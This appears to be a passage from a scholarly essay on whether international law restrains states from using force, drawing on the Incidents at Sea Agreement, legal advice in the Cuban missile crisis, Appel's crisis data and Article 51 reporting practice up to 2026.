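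These votes count against the idea that nobody can break the law. Hurd himself accepts that a state cannot make a war lawful just by calling it defensive, and he thinks the need for a legal argument makes some wars, such as wars for profit, harder to start. But a vote shows only how other states judged an attack after it happened. Schachter concedes that nobody can say with confidence that the prospect of condemnation has stopped a government from using force.

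Ambiguity causes few attacks, whether the rule against force has a clear core or can be interpreted to suit whatever a powerful state needs. If the core is clear, most governments that break the rule know they are breaking it. If the rule is that flexible, its vagueness helps the attacker defend a decision made for other reasons, and the attacker's lawyers would respond to a clearer text by looking for another argument. Honest doubt remains plausible in a few kinds of case, such as rescues and responses to an attack that seems imminent.

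### The propensity to comply in a crisis

Chayes and Chayes expect states to comply with treaties for reasons of efficiency, interests and norms. Efficiency, which here means not having to recalculate costs and benefits for each decision, counts for little because governments do recalculate before a war. The argument from interests relies partly on the slow making of a treaty, which encourages officials to take a long view. Chayes and Chayes contrast this with day-to-day foreign policy, which is made under imminent deadlines and focuses on short-term costs and benefits. A decision to attack usually looks more like day-to-day policy. It may also involve fewer people, since a leader planning a surprise raid has good reason to tell few people, and many officials who would normally defend a treaty may never hear of the plan. Early trade officials felt embarrassed at breaking rules they had helped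 to write, but officials today won't feel this about the UN Charter, because its drafters left office decades ago.

The model's claim that norms influence governments fits decisions to attack somewhat better. Governments defend almost every use of force by citing the Charter, and Schachter thinks this is more than hypocrisy. A justification has to be credible to citizens and allies, so a government must make its conduct fit the justification to some extent. That may limit how, or for how long, it fights, even when it does not prevent the attack.

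Joyner gives a more general reason for doubt. He accepts that pressure from other states can produce compliance, and cites Chayes and Chayes among those who have shown how. But he thinks this pressure works in most areas of international law because states there are already close to complying, have to give up fairly little to do so, and expect each other to do the same. A government that believes its survival is at stake will not accept the sacrifice, and it will not expect a rival in the same position to hold back. Downs and colleagues similarly argue that high compliance with undemanding treaties is little evidence that states will comply with demanding ones.

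Joyner would therefore turn the rules on force into political norms that are not legally binding. He expects these norms to influence governments about as much as the present rules do, without discrediting the rest of international law each time a powerful state ignores them. His argument is strongest for governments that already believe they must attack, and weaker when force would be useful but not vital, because a legal objection may still persuade a divided cabinet.

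### How much war can a treaty tolerate?

Chayes and Chayes's comparison with speed limits fits attacks poorly. A country that exceeds its limit on ozone-depleting chemicals does a little harm to everyone, whereas an attack harms one country, which may not survive it. Most of the governments whose tolerance sets the acceptable level of compliance are not the ones under attack.

The idea still describes how states behave. They often treat a border shooting or a clash between ships as an incident to contain, and Schachter observes that they generally respond proportionately. Much larger breaches have not ended the Charter either. Chayes and Chayes argue that most parties to a treaty keep complying even when others defect, and most states maintained peaceful relations with their neighbours after the invasions of Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022.

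A treaty can survive a breach and still be weaker afterwards. In *What Remains of Law Against War*, O'Connell (2024) writes that the law against war "appears to be dead", though she believes it still binds every state. She calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine the most serious breach since 1945. In March 2022, 141 of the UN's 193 members voted to deplore it as a violation of Article 2(4), while five voted against, 35 abstained and 12 were absent. O'Connell partly attributes the reluctance to condemn the invasion, and the law's decline, to the United States and its allies, which have repeatedly used force on thin legal grounds. Many people in poorer countries see a double standard. On her account, tolerating violations by some states has made others less willing to obey the rule or defend it.

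### Punishing a single attack

The enforcement model has its own difficulty with a single attack. A penalty deters a state only if it costs at least as much as the breach would gain, and destroying a rival's reactor may benefit the attacker for years. Suppose that a strike brings a benefit of *b* in the period when it happens and in every later one. With a discount factor of *d*, the total is worth *b* / (1 − *d*). A punishment that costs the attacker *l* in each of the next *T* periods will deter the strike only if

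*b* / (1 − *d*) ≤ *l* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*^*T*)

With invented figures of *b* = 10 and *d* = 0.95, for example, the strike is worth 200. Sanctions that took 10 from the attacker in each of five periods would reduce that value by only about 43. To deter the attack, they would have to take nearly 47 in each of the five periods. Permanent sanctions would need to take only about 10.5 a period, but other governments would have to maintain them forever.

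The result depends heavily on how long the gain lasts. If the target can rebuild within five periods, the strike is worth only about 45, and sanctions of 10 a period nearly cancel the benefit. A target that can retaliate on its own may deter the attack without any sanctions.

Punishment is also harder to organise than in a trade dispute. When a trading partner cheats, the injured state can raise its own tariffs again. The closest equivalent after an air strike is to strike back, but a weak country may be unable to do that, so other states would have to punish the attacker themselves. They also cannot offer to lift sanctions once the attacker has put things right, because it cannot undo the strike. An invasion leaves more to bargain over. The General Assembly could demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine because Russian troops were still there.

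### Open strikes and covert sabotage

The likelihood of discovery deters a violator only if discovery would spoil the gain. An attacker who launches an overt air strike has already accepted that discovery is certain. The reactor stays destroyed after the news gets out, so the attack keeps nearly all its value, and any deterrence has to come from how others react.

With covert sabotage, other governments may see the damage without knowing who caused it, so the chance that they identify the saboteur matters. Identification may expose a method the saboteur hoped to use again and bring retaliation, but it does not repair the machinery, and the saboteur keeps much of the gain. Secrecy also spares the saboteur from having to explain itself, which gives other governments little to challenge through jawboning. Even a government with proof may keep it private to protect its sources, as Carnegie and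 Carson found with other violations.

An air strike can have some of the same advantages if both sides keep quiet. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a site in Syria, and neither government said much about it. In April 2008 American intelligence officials briefed Congress, and the public learned of claims that the site was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Some commentators took the lack of formal condemnation as a sign that other states had accepted the attack. Joyner thinks that reads too much into their silence, because those states had so few confirmed facts to judge.

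### The agreement on incidents at sea

The managerial model is much better at explaining clashes that no government planned. During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into a worldwide one, and its ships often operated close to American ones. Aircraft flew low over warships, and ships collided or made threatening manoeuvres. A commander who misread one of these encounters could start a battle. Under current American rules, commanders must defend their ships against a demonstrated hostile intent, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* points out that intent can be hard to judge under pressure. In 2017 a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of an American destroyer at more than 500 knots.

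The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staff conducted the talks in only two sessions of nine days, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, at the summit that also produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The agreement sets rules for ships and aircraft on and over the high seas. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side must take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other's formations and avoid manoeuvres in heavy traffic. Ships watching the other navy must keep a safe distance. The rules also forbid simulated attacks and shining searchlights on the other side's bridge, protect aircraft carriers during flight operations, and provide standard signals for crews to tell one another what they are doing. The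 two governments extended the rules to non-military ships in 1973, a change that came out of the first annual review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

Some of the agreement's language is vague on purpose. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question, which they have never resolved. The agreement also doesn't cover submarines tracking one another, because the Americans insisted on leaving that out.

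Each navy raises its complaints through the other's naval attaché and then at a yearly meeting. Naval officers run the process on both sides. Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers this one reason the process has succeeded, since some of those officers might have to apply the rules at sea.

The process was severely tested in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States sent a landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, then complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days. Two more incidents followed. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might call this a breach of the agreement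 and insist on renegotiating it, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Its hosts were annoyed and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under President Reagan, did not favour leniency towards Moscow, but in 1983 he said that the agreement had "worked very well". When a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Moscow complained. This is close to the process that Chayes and Chayes describe, and some of the conduct it corrected was deliberate harassment.

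The number of incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012), who partly credits the agreement. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but relations between the two governments were also improving, and the United States was leaving Vietnam, where the war had brought the two navies into closer contact. Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by Winkler, mentions over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the United States and either the Soviet and Russian navy or the Chinese one. That total is hard to compare with the earlier figures because it combines two rivals and may use a different definition of an incident.

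The 1972 agreement gave the two navies shared signals, a clearer idea of what each side found dangerous and a regular occasion to complain. Advocates of enforcement could credit the threat of harassment in return, but that threat already existed before 1972, when incidents were more common, so it probably doesn't explain the change alone. The agreement was also easier to keep than a limit on weapons, because neither navy wanted a collision.

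The agreement has been less useful when one side wants a confrontation. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet Navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese ships working on the recovery. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American warships that had entered Soviet waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The two governments then agreed on a common interpretation of that right, which is how the managerial model would resolve an unclear rule. But Russian aircraft resumed dangerous passes over American ships after the conflicts in Ukraine and Syria began, and in November 2017 a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. The two sides still held their yearly talks in July 2017 and, according to the U.S. Navy, resumed them after the pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020.

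### American arrangements with China

The United States and China have weaker arrangements. Their 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement provides for talks on safety at sea, and a later memorandum calls for the two sides to assess incidents each year under that agreement. They have also accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which is not legally binding. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* describes their understandings as ambiguous and voluntary. It suggests that a binding agreement might force the two governments to confront their disagreements about the law of the sea, including what "due regard" and "peaceful purposes" require of foreign warships and aircraft.

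Pedrozo opposes a U.S.-China version of the 1972 agreement. According to UNCLOS Debate's summary of his case, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, he argues that international rules for preventing collisions already cover the danger. He also points to what he calls China's broken promises and intimidation of its neighbours in the South China Sea. If he is right that the dangerous encounters are part of a policy, better signals between ships will prevent few of them.

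Consultation has also proved easier to interrupt with China than with the Soviet Union. In 1980 the United States attended its scheduled talks in Moscow because it wanted to complain about violations. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime safety talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. This closed the channel while Chinese forces were exercising around the island. The US and Chinese militaries did not resume the talks until 2024.

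## What did legal advice do in the Cuban missile crisis?

In October 1962 the United States government spent several days deciding whether to bomb Cuba, and chose a naval blockade instead. Abram Chayes was then the State Department's Legal Adviser, and his office told the president's advisers what it thought the UN Charter allowed. The crisis is a rare case of a founder of the managerial model taking part in a deliberate decision to use force and then trying to work out what the law had contributed, which Chayes did in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1974).

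The book gives law three roles in a crisis. Law can rule out some of a government's options, provide a public justification for the one it chooses, and supply organisations and procedures, such as a council that can meet and vote. According to Opinio Juris' *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Chayes stressed how indeterminate the law is, but argued that critics can still tell a persuasive legal case from a specious one. A government that expects to defend itself in public therefore has a reason to examine its plans first.

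### Why the lawyers turned to the OAS

On 14 October an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and called together a group of advisers, later known as the Executive Committee (ExComm). They soon settled on two main options. One was a surprise air strike on the bases, possibly followed by an invasion. The other was a blockade to stop more weapons from arriving, combined with a demand that Moscow remove the missiles already there.

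Both options were uses of force. Chayes explained in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that a blockade uses naval force against neutral ships as well as Soviet ones, so it too needed a justification under the UN Charter. Self-defence was the obvious one, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and nobody had fired the missiles. If installing them counted as an attack, the Soviet Union could say the same about American missiles in Turkey and Italy.

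Some American officials privately agreed that the two deployments were hard to tell apart. Colman (2019), in *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’*, quotes a State Department planner, L. W. Fuller, who called the distinction between "offensive" missiles in Cuba and "defensive" ones in Turkey "a plain, subjective rationalisation". Cuba had consented to the missiles, and the United States never denied its right to consent.

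The lawyers therefore looked for a body that could authorise force without an armed attack. The Soviet Union would veto any such authorisation in the Security Council, and officials doubted that they could win a convincing majority in the General Assembly. That left the Organization of American States (OAS). Under the Rio Treaty of 1947, its members could decide by a two-thirds vote to take measures, including armed force, in response to an aggression short of armed attack or another threat to the peace of the Americas. The UN Charter allowed regional bodies to deal with regional threats to peace, so the lawyers could present measures approved by the OAS as collective action under the Charter.

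In theory, the OAS could have approved bombing as easily as a blockade. CIA director John McCone wrote in *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* that its approval "would excuse any use of force". But the United States could not ask some twenty governments to vote on a surprise attack without giving it away. Chayes told WGBH that his office's advice therefore effectively ruled out an air strike or an invasion, at least at the beginning. The constraint came from the procedure, since no rule the lawyers cited treated bombing differently from a blockade.

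The OAS argument had a weak point in Article 53 of the Charter, which bars regional bodies from taking "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation. In September, before the missiles were found, members of Congress were calling for a blockade, and Chayes studied whether it would be legal. He wrote that a blockade backed by the OAS could be regarded as enforcement action, and that the Soviet veto would make authorisation impossible. By October his office was arguing the opposite. His deputy, Leonard Meeker, told ExComm that the United States had a "reasonably good argument" that Article 53 did not apply, and that it could in any case block a hostile vote in the Council. Colman sees a tension here between government lawyers' two jobs, judging a policy and defending it.

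### How much law did the advisers discuss?

Chayes recalled that thirteen senior advisers spent "a whole morning" on the legal arguments, in something like a moot court, but he was not at that meeting. Meeker was, and in his account, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), law played a much smaller part in a discussion that lasted until about seven in the evening.

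The meeting on 19 October opened with an intelligence briefing. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, then asked about the legal position. Nicholas Katzenbach, the Deputy Attorney General, said that self-defence would justify American action. Meeker replied that the missiles were not an armed attack and explained how the OAS could authorise a "defensive quarantine". Edward Martin, responsible for Latin America, expected to win the necessary fourteen votes at once and perhaps eighteen or nineteen within a day. Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the president's brother, worried about what would happen if the vote failed. The group then discussed whether a blockade could get the missiles out and how soon the missiles would be ready to fire.

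The president had leaned towards a blockade before the lawyers spoke. McCone recorded it as the president's "tentative decision" from the previous evening. But McGeorge Bundy, the National Security Adviser, reopened the question that morning by arguing for an air strike. The Treasury Secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and McCone also favoured one.

Most of the senior advisers probably knew the legal arguments already, since lawyers in the State, Defense and Justice departments had studied possible action against Cuba weeks earlier. Chayes remembered the three departments' conclusions as much the same. Lawyers in all three saw a role for the Organization of American States (OAS), but the Justice Department's paper also claimed that the Monroe Doctrine, President Monroe's 1823 warning to European powers to keep out of the Americas, gave the United States a wider right of self-defence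 in its own hemisphere. The lawyer who wrote that paper later recalled Kennedy responding, "What the hell is that?", and the government left the doctrine out of its legal case.

Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, was the best-known opponent of the lawyers' advice. Chayes remembered him arguing that law did not apply in such a situation. In Meeker's record, Acheson made the more limited claim that self-defence was "an entirely sufficient justification" and said he could not accept a requirement for OAS approval. The two positions have much the same effect if a government may decide for itself when an unfired missile justifies self-defence.

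Robert Kennedy was on the other side of the policy debate, but he was no more impressed by the OAS requirement. As the morning session broke up, he said there was ample legal basis for a blockade. Meeker agreed, provided that the OAS adopted a suitable resolution. "That's all political; it's not legal," Kennedy answered. On his way out he told Katzenbach, half joking, to remember who his boss was. Years later he wrote that the OAS vote had given the quarantine its legal basis and saved the United States from acting as an "outlaw".

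Kennedy's recordings of other ExComm meetings also contain some legal discussion. *In the Court of World Opinion* (Appel 2012), a University of Maryland dissertation, quotes Under Secretary of State George Ball's warning that a blockade without a declaration of war would be illegal and would cause difficulty with allies. Rusk answered that the Rio Treaty could authorise a blockade. Many more of the quoted passages concern the loss of allied support or the memory of Pearl Harbor, Japan's 1941 surprise attack on the United States. Ball wrote to the president that a surprise attack on Cuba would destroy the country's "moral position".

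Appel treats these remarks as evidence that law mattered, because the advisers expected allies to react badly to an illegitimate attack. He concedes in a footnote that they were talking about morality rather than law, but relies on Chayes's argument that men so familiar with the law must have been aware of the legal overtones. That seems to overstate the law's influence. An official can object to a great power's surprise attack on a small country without thinking about Article 2(4). Robert Kennedy, who pressed the moral objection hardest, dismissed the OAS requirement as politics.

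Chayes claimed only a modest role for the law. He called the decision "over-determined", meaning that there were enough other reasons for a milder response that the law's influence could not be isolated. He also noticed that people used the law selectively. Supporters of a blockade emphasised it while supporters of an air strike played it down, much as they did with the air force's admission that bombing might miss some of the missiles. On this account, the lawyers strengthened the case for a blockade, but the argument had begun without them.

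### The vote and what it was worth

Kennedy announced the quarantine on television on 22 October, before the OAS had met. The next day, OAS members approved the quarantine unanimously within five or six hours. Chayes took the original resolution and ran three blocks to the White House, where Bundy's secretary retyped the proclamation to cite the vote. Kennedy then signed it, and the Navy had no authority to stop ships until he did.

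Seeking the OAS vote carried some risk. Officials needed an extra day to reach the Latin American heads of state, while work on the missiles continued and the chance of a press leak grew. The government would probably not have accepted this delay if it had thought the vote was only for show. But the president would not let the OAS stop him. On 22 October he told congressional leaders that if it refused its support he would impose an "illegal" blockade, though he might also consider declaring war. He had already ordered the military to prepare air strikes in case the blockade failed.

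The vote was more useful as a public justification. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, was addressing the Security Council when a colleague handed him news of the vote, and he stopped to read it out. Chayes thought the vote's effect went well beyond the legal point, because it showed that countries in the same hemisphere as the missiles took the threat seriously. American embassies asked for the legal case so insistently that the State Department sent its full memorandum to every post.

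Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wanted "the best legal case" for use at the UN. He also had to consider domestic opinion, since 36 per cent of respondents to one newspaper poll opposed the blockade. He does not seem to have cared much whether the case was right. When a member of parliament mentioned piracy, he said it was not the moment for "the niceties of international law", and he told the Canadian prime minister that legal criticisms were "sterile and irrelevant". Colman concludes that allied governments supported the United States out of political self-interest but still needed a legal position to defend at home.

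The unanimous vote is also imperfect evidence of what Latin American governments believed. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Colman cites, attributes it partly to "deft coercion" involving American economic aid. The United States had also chosen the one international body in which it was confident of winning. It submitted a resolution to the Security Council asking for the removal of the missiles, but did not expect the Council to adopt it.

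### Was the quarantine lawful?

Quincy Wright, an American scholar of international law, thought the US quarantine of Cuba was unlawful. In his view, a sovereign state may take whatever defensive measures it thinks necessary on its own territory unless a treaty forbids them, and Cuba had broken no treaty by accepting the missiles. But he thought the United States was obliged to respect freedom of the seas and to take threats to the peace to the UN before acting alone, and could use force only under UN authority or in self-defence against an armed attack.

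Most American jurists who published an opinion in the next few years disagreed with Wright, but many of them defended the quarantine as self-defence, the argument that Chayes and Meeker had avoided. Chayes thought relying on self-defence would have implied that each nation's discretion, rather than the law, governed the situation. His own theory convinced fewer people, and he admitted to WGBH that it had "soft spots".

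The British government's lawyers concluded that the quarantine could not be a "pacific blockade", an older category of blockade short of war, because it applied to ships from countries other than Cuba. Meeker explained that the administration had called the operation a quarantine to avoid implying a state of war, but Richard Gardner, an American official at the UN, wrote privately that a different name could not justify a blockade.

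Diplomats in Canberra noticed that Australia might one day want to host American missiles. If Soviet bases in Cuba were an act of aggression, the Soviet Union could say the same of American weapons in Australia and impose its own quarantine. After the crisis, Harlan Cleveland, who ran the State Department's office for international organisations, raised a similar worry. He objected to the doctrine that a regional body may use force unless the UN specifically rejects its action, because he feared that Moscow would use it to send the Warsaw Pact, its own alliance, against an eastern European country trying to break away. The doctrine is especially useful to permanent members of the Security Council because they can veto such a rejection.

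Chayes went further in the same interview, conceding that a president at the brink of war may be justified in setting law aside. He recalled that Abraham Lincoln had taken actions in the Civil War that were inconsistent with the Constitution, reasoning that he should not save one clause and lose the whole document. But Chayes objected to ignoring law, because he regarded it as a store of what nations had learned from earlier conflicts.

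This duty to think about the rule is much weaker than a duty to obey it. A government may consult its lawyers, weigh their advice seriously and still break the treaty. Such deliberation doesn't count as compliance, though it may do some good if it exposes a poor plan.

### Fear of nuclear war

The simplest rival explanation for American restraint is that Kennedy feared nuclear war, and Chayes accepted much of it. The United States had complete conventional superiority around Cuba and could, Chayes said, have "just moved in there and mopped up". The remote possibility that a few Soviet missiles would hit American territory was one of the strongest restraints on the president.

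According to the records of 19 October, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, warned that killing Soviet personnel in Cuba could lead to nuclear war. He also urged his colleagues to prepare a strong legal case because the Soviets cared about legal arguments. Rusk wanted a pause after any American action so that both governments could step back and one move would not lead inexorably to the next.

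Appel answers that American officials did not expect the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war on purpose, citing an intelligence estimate of 20 October. This does not fully answer the objection, because Rusk feared a war that neither side intended. Appel does not deny that nuclear weapons mattered, and claims only that law also contributed. The records do not contradict this claim, but they provide no way to measure how much law contributed.

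The political scientist Radhika Withana attributes part of the outcome of the crisis to skilful American use of legal argument. Colman reports a consensus among historians that Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles because Soviet forces were weak in the Caribbean and because he saw the danger of catastrophic escalation. In Colman's view, the Soviet Union retreated even though it had the better legal case. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and unofficially committed to removing its missiles from Turkey within months.

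### Crises from 1946 to 2005

A single crisis with so many possible causes cannot show whether legality usually affects a decision to use force. Appel tried to find out by comparing 303 international crises between 1946 and 2005, which he divided into 466 pairs of states. In each pair, the "challenger" was the state that first expressed dissatisfaction with the existing situation, and the other was the "target".

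For each state, he established the facts and then decided whether international law gave it a right to use force. In the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, for example, he judged that the attack by the armed group Hezbollah was serious enough to be an armed attack, but that Lebanon was not legally responsible for it. He therefore recorded that Israel had no right to use force against Lebanon, although Israel's prime minister had claimed one. Once Israel attacked on a large scale, Lebanon acquired a right of self-defence.

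Appel then checked which states escalated, meaning they took part in severe clashes or full-scale war. The adjusted figures in this table are his estimates after allowing for alliances, military power, type of government, distance and the seriousness of the crisis.

| | Legal right to use force | No legal right |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers that escalated | 34 of 46 (74%) | 151 of 420 (36%) |
| Adjusted estimate | 65% | 34% |
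| Targets that escalated | 62 of 98 (63%) | 88 of 368 (24%) |
| Adjusted estimate | 56% | 16% |

The differences are large, but the law may not explain them. A state usually acquires a legal right to use force by being attacked, and attacked states tend to fight back regardless of the law. Appel tested this by separating out states that had suffered an attack too minor to create a right of self-defence. These states escalated about as rarely as states that had not been attacked, and less often than states with a legal right to use force. He concludes that governments respond to the legal threshold rather than to force as such.

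The test helps less than he suggests, because his legal threshold also measures how serious an attack was. Under his rules, neither a border incident without casualties or damage nor an isolated attack creates a right of self-defence. A government would have less reason to go to war over such incidents even without the Charter. His data also begin once a crisis is under way, so they cannot show how often legal objections keep a government from starting one.

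The results are weakest for the kind of state that might consider a preventive strike. Among challengers that were major powers or much stronger than their opponents, the legal prohibition was associated with reductions in escalation of only 11 to 13 per cent. The results for these two groups were not statistically significant, and neither was the result for challengers in the gravest crises. Appel explains that powerful states can withstand the consequences of breaking the law, as he thinks the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

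Under Appel's measure, a blockade that nobody resists counts as restraint because it involves no severe clash. Chayes, however, began from the premise that a blockade is a use of force. If Wright read the law correctly, Kennedy violated the UN Charter even though he avoided escalation in Appel's sense.

### A poor fit for the managerial model

Chayes and Chayes discuss the missile crisis in their 1993 article, under the heading of ambiguity. They write that it would be "foolish to contend" that the legal position determined Kennedy's decision, and claim only that the supposed need for OAS approval was one of the arguments that led him to begin with a quarantine rather than an air strike. The surviving records support this limited claim.

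The heading fits less well, because the State Department's lawyers had little doubt that the missiles were not an armed attack. It was uncertain whether an OAS vote could substitute for a Security Council decision, and the lawyers resolved that question in favour of the policy they were defending. American trade lawyers did much the same with the "voluntary" limits on Japanese steel.

The managerial process was also mostly missing, because the United States kept its deliberations secret until 22 October from almost every government that might have questioned it. The argument over the Charter took place inside the US government, among officials who all wanted the missiles removed. Koh's picture of officials who must first overcome their own lawyers describes this better than jawboning does. Even so, Meeker was a deputy legal adviser speaking to cabinet members, and Katzenbach had already offered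 them self-defence as an alternative legal justification.

Appel's explanation of why law matters is closer to the enforcement model. He thinks governments hold back because they expect to lose foreign support if they attack unlawfully, a loss Downs would count as a penalty. Appel finds that international organisations are at least 38 per cent less likely to back a state that breaks the law. Rusk's fear that a surprise strike would leave the United States isolated, with its alliances "crumbling", fits this theory well.

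The lawyers' advice favoured a measure that Kennedy could suspend or withdraw. The Navy boarded and inspected only one ship, the *Marucla*, and Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, after Moscow had agreed to remove its bombers as well as its missiles from Cuba. The two governments negotiated during those weeks, which would have been much harder after an air strike that killed Soviet troops.

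## Do reporting duties and courts restrain states that use force?

In October 1962 American officials discussed the law before they acted, although the UN Charter did not oblige them to. The Charter requires states to report self-defence to the Security Council only after they have used force. Its other managerial tool is the peaceful settlement of disputes, which can include a case at the International Court of Justice. If the managerial model explains much about war, at least one of these tools should sometimes have held back a government that wanted to use force.

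### How an Article 51 report works

The reporting process starts after a government has decided to attack. Officials draft a letter claiming self-defence, and the country's UN ambassador sends it to the president of the Security Council or to the UN Secretary-General. The UN publishes it, often within days. The legal advisers of Council members usually discuss the issues informally, according to *The United Nations in Hindsight*, an article by the think tank Security Council Report, published by Just Security. The letter does not require the Council to meet or take any other action, and the Council has no procedure for deciding whether the claim is sound.

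A government satisfies Article 51's reporting requirement by giving notice that it is acting in self-defence. It does not have to supply evidence, explain why force was necessary, or report in writing. Green (2015), in *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions*, mentions that Britain reported its 1958 intervention in Jordan orally, during a Security Council debate.

States report to the Security Council after using force in self-defence because the Charter's drafters saw self-defence as a stopgap until the Council, alerted by the report, took over. Nobody could expect a country facing an invasion to notify the Council before defending itself. A 1944 draft of the Charter would have kept the Council "fully informed" of what regional alliances had "in contemplation" as well as what they had done. That wording survives in Article 54, on regional bodies, but Article 51, on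 self-defence, covers only "measures taken".

A government planning a surprise raid does not have to explain it to the Security Council until the raid has begun. The reporting duty can affect the decision to attack only if officials think ahead to the letter they will have to write and doubt they can make it convincing.

Failing to report has little consequence. Most lawyers think that a state acting in lawful self-defence does not become an aggressor by failing to report. In 1986 the International Court treated a missing report only as possible evidence that a government was not "itself convinced" it was acting in self-defence.

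### What governments report

Governments report much more often than they used to. *A historical overview of reporting under Article 51* (Sievers and Daws, 2021) counts 16 cases in the 40 years before the 1986 judgment and 79 in the 33 years after it, about six times as many a year. The judgment gave governments a reason to report, but the Cold War also ended soon afterwards, which made reporting more worthwhile because the Security Council could sometimes agree.

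Other counts differ widely because it is often unclear what qualifies as a report. Sievers and Daws treat the 28 letters that Argentina sent during the Falklands war as one case. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) lists letters separately and includes over 400 communications from 1945 to 2018. In February 2025 Mexico said that states had invoked Article 51 at least 78 times since 2021, or roughly 19 times a year. In some of those instances, states may have been warning about the future rather than reporting action they had taken.

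Green studied the letters themselves and found 200 from 1998 to 2013. Iraq sent 103 of them between 1999 and 2002, each about an alleged intrusion by American or British aircraft. Most of his analysis covers only the other 97.

Green filtered a database of armed conflicts to estimate how many reports were missing. The results suggested that states had made 141 claims of self-defence in the same sixteen years, down from 169 in the previous sixteen. Because claims had not increased, he infers that compliance had improved, and he concludes that states now report most of their self-defence actions.

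His own figures make that last conclusion doubtful. States sent 41 of the 97 letters before using any force, and 39 of these only reserved a right to respond to an unspecified threat. Only 56 letters dealt with action already taken, and some of them concerned the same fighting. States therefore reported at most about 40 per cent of the 141 claims, unless single letters often covered several claims. Kenya promised a report on its 2011 operation in Somalia but never sent one. France publicly claimed collective self-defence when it intervened in Mali in 2013, but did not report the intervention either.

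When governments did report an action, they were fairly prompt. They sent ten of the 56 letters on the day the action began and another 21 within a week, though they sent ten more than a month after it began.

Most of the letters contained very little information, and about three quarters were only one or two pages long. Eritrea's letter on its 1998 conflict with Ethiopia was one of the longest, at eleven pages, but only one line covered Eritrea's own military response. Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, but only three of the 200 reports mentioned proportionality. Only Iran, in 2001, seriously tried to show that it had met the requirement.

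None of the Security Council's formal decisions between 1998 and 2013 referred to an Article 51 report, and Green found no member mentioning one in an open meeting. The Council took 139 decisions on subjects that overlapped with a report, about 5 per cent of its output, but nobody can tell whether the reports influenced them. A state can put its case on the Council's agenda by asking in its report, but Green found no state that had done so.

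Green concludes that the value of the duty to report is "at most, potential", and wonders whether a mass of unread paperwork is any better than the near-silence of the Cold War. He suspects a vicious circle in which governments write little because nobody uses the letters, and nobody uses them because they contain so little. Governments sometimes have better reasons to be brief, since details can help an enemy and a formal accusation may make a dispute harder to settle.

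Reporting under the Montreal Protocol also began badly, but it had a secretariat and a committee to pursue missing figures. The UN Charter does not specify what an Article 51 letter must contain, and nobody at the UN has the job of asking for a better one. The poor record of Article 51 reporting is therefore stronger evidence against the Charter's weak version of reporting than against reporting in general.

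### The letters of 2025 and 2026

Recent practice is just as uneven, even between partners in the same attack.

| Use of force | Letter to the Council | Did it cite Article 51? |
|---|---|---|
| India in Pakistan, May 2025 | None | – |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | After 4 days | No |
| United States in Iran, June 2025 | After 5 days | Yes |
| Thailand, border clashes with Cambodia, July 2025 | Sent | Yes |
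| Cambodia, the same clashes | Sent | No |
| United States in Venezuela, January 2026 | None | – |
| United States in Iran, February 2026 | After 10 days | Yes |
| Israel in Iran, February 2026 | After 10 days | Reportedly |

India used the language of self-defence in public after it struck Pakistani territory in response to a terrorist attack, but it did not report the strike to the Security Council. It also did not report a 2019 air strike on a training camp in Pakistan, which it called a "non-military pre-emptive action". Sievers and Daws (*In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*, 2019) think India chose that phrase mainly for political reasons. The phrase also let India avoid holding Pakistan responsible for the bombing that had prompted the 2019 strike.

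Thailand and Cambodia both described their military action in some detail, and each claimed to be defending itself. They had sent the Council contradictory accounts of an earlier border clash in 2008. Other governments can learn from such letters what is in dispute, but somebody still has to establish who fired first.

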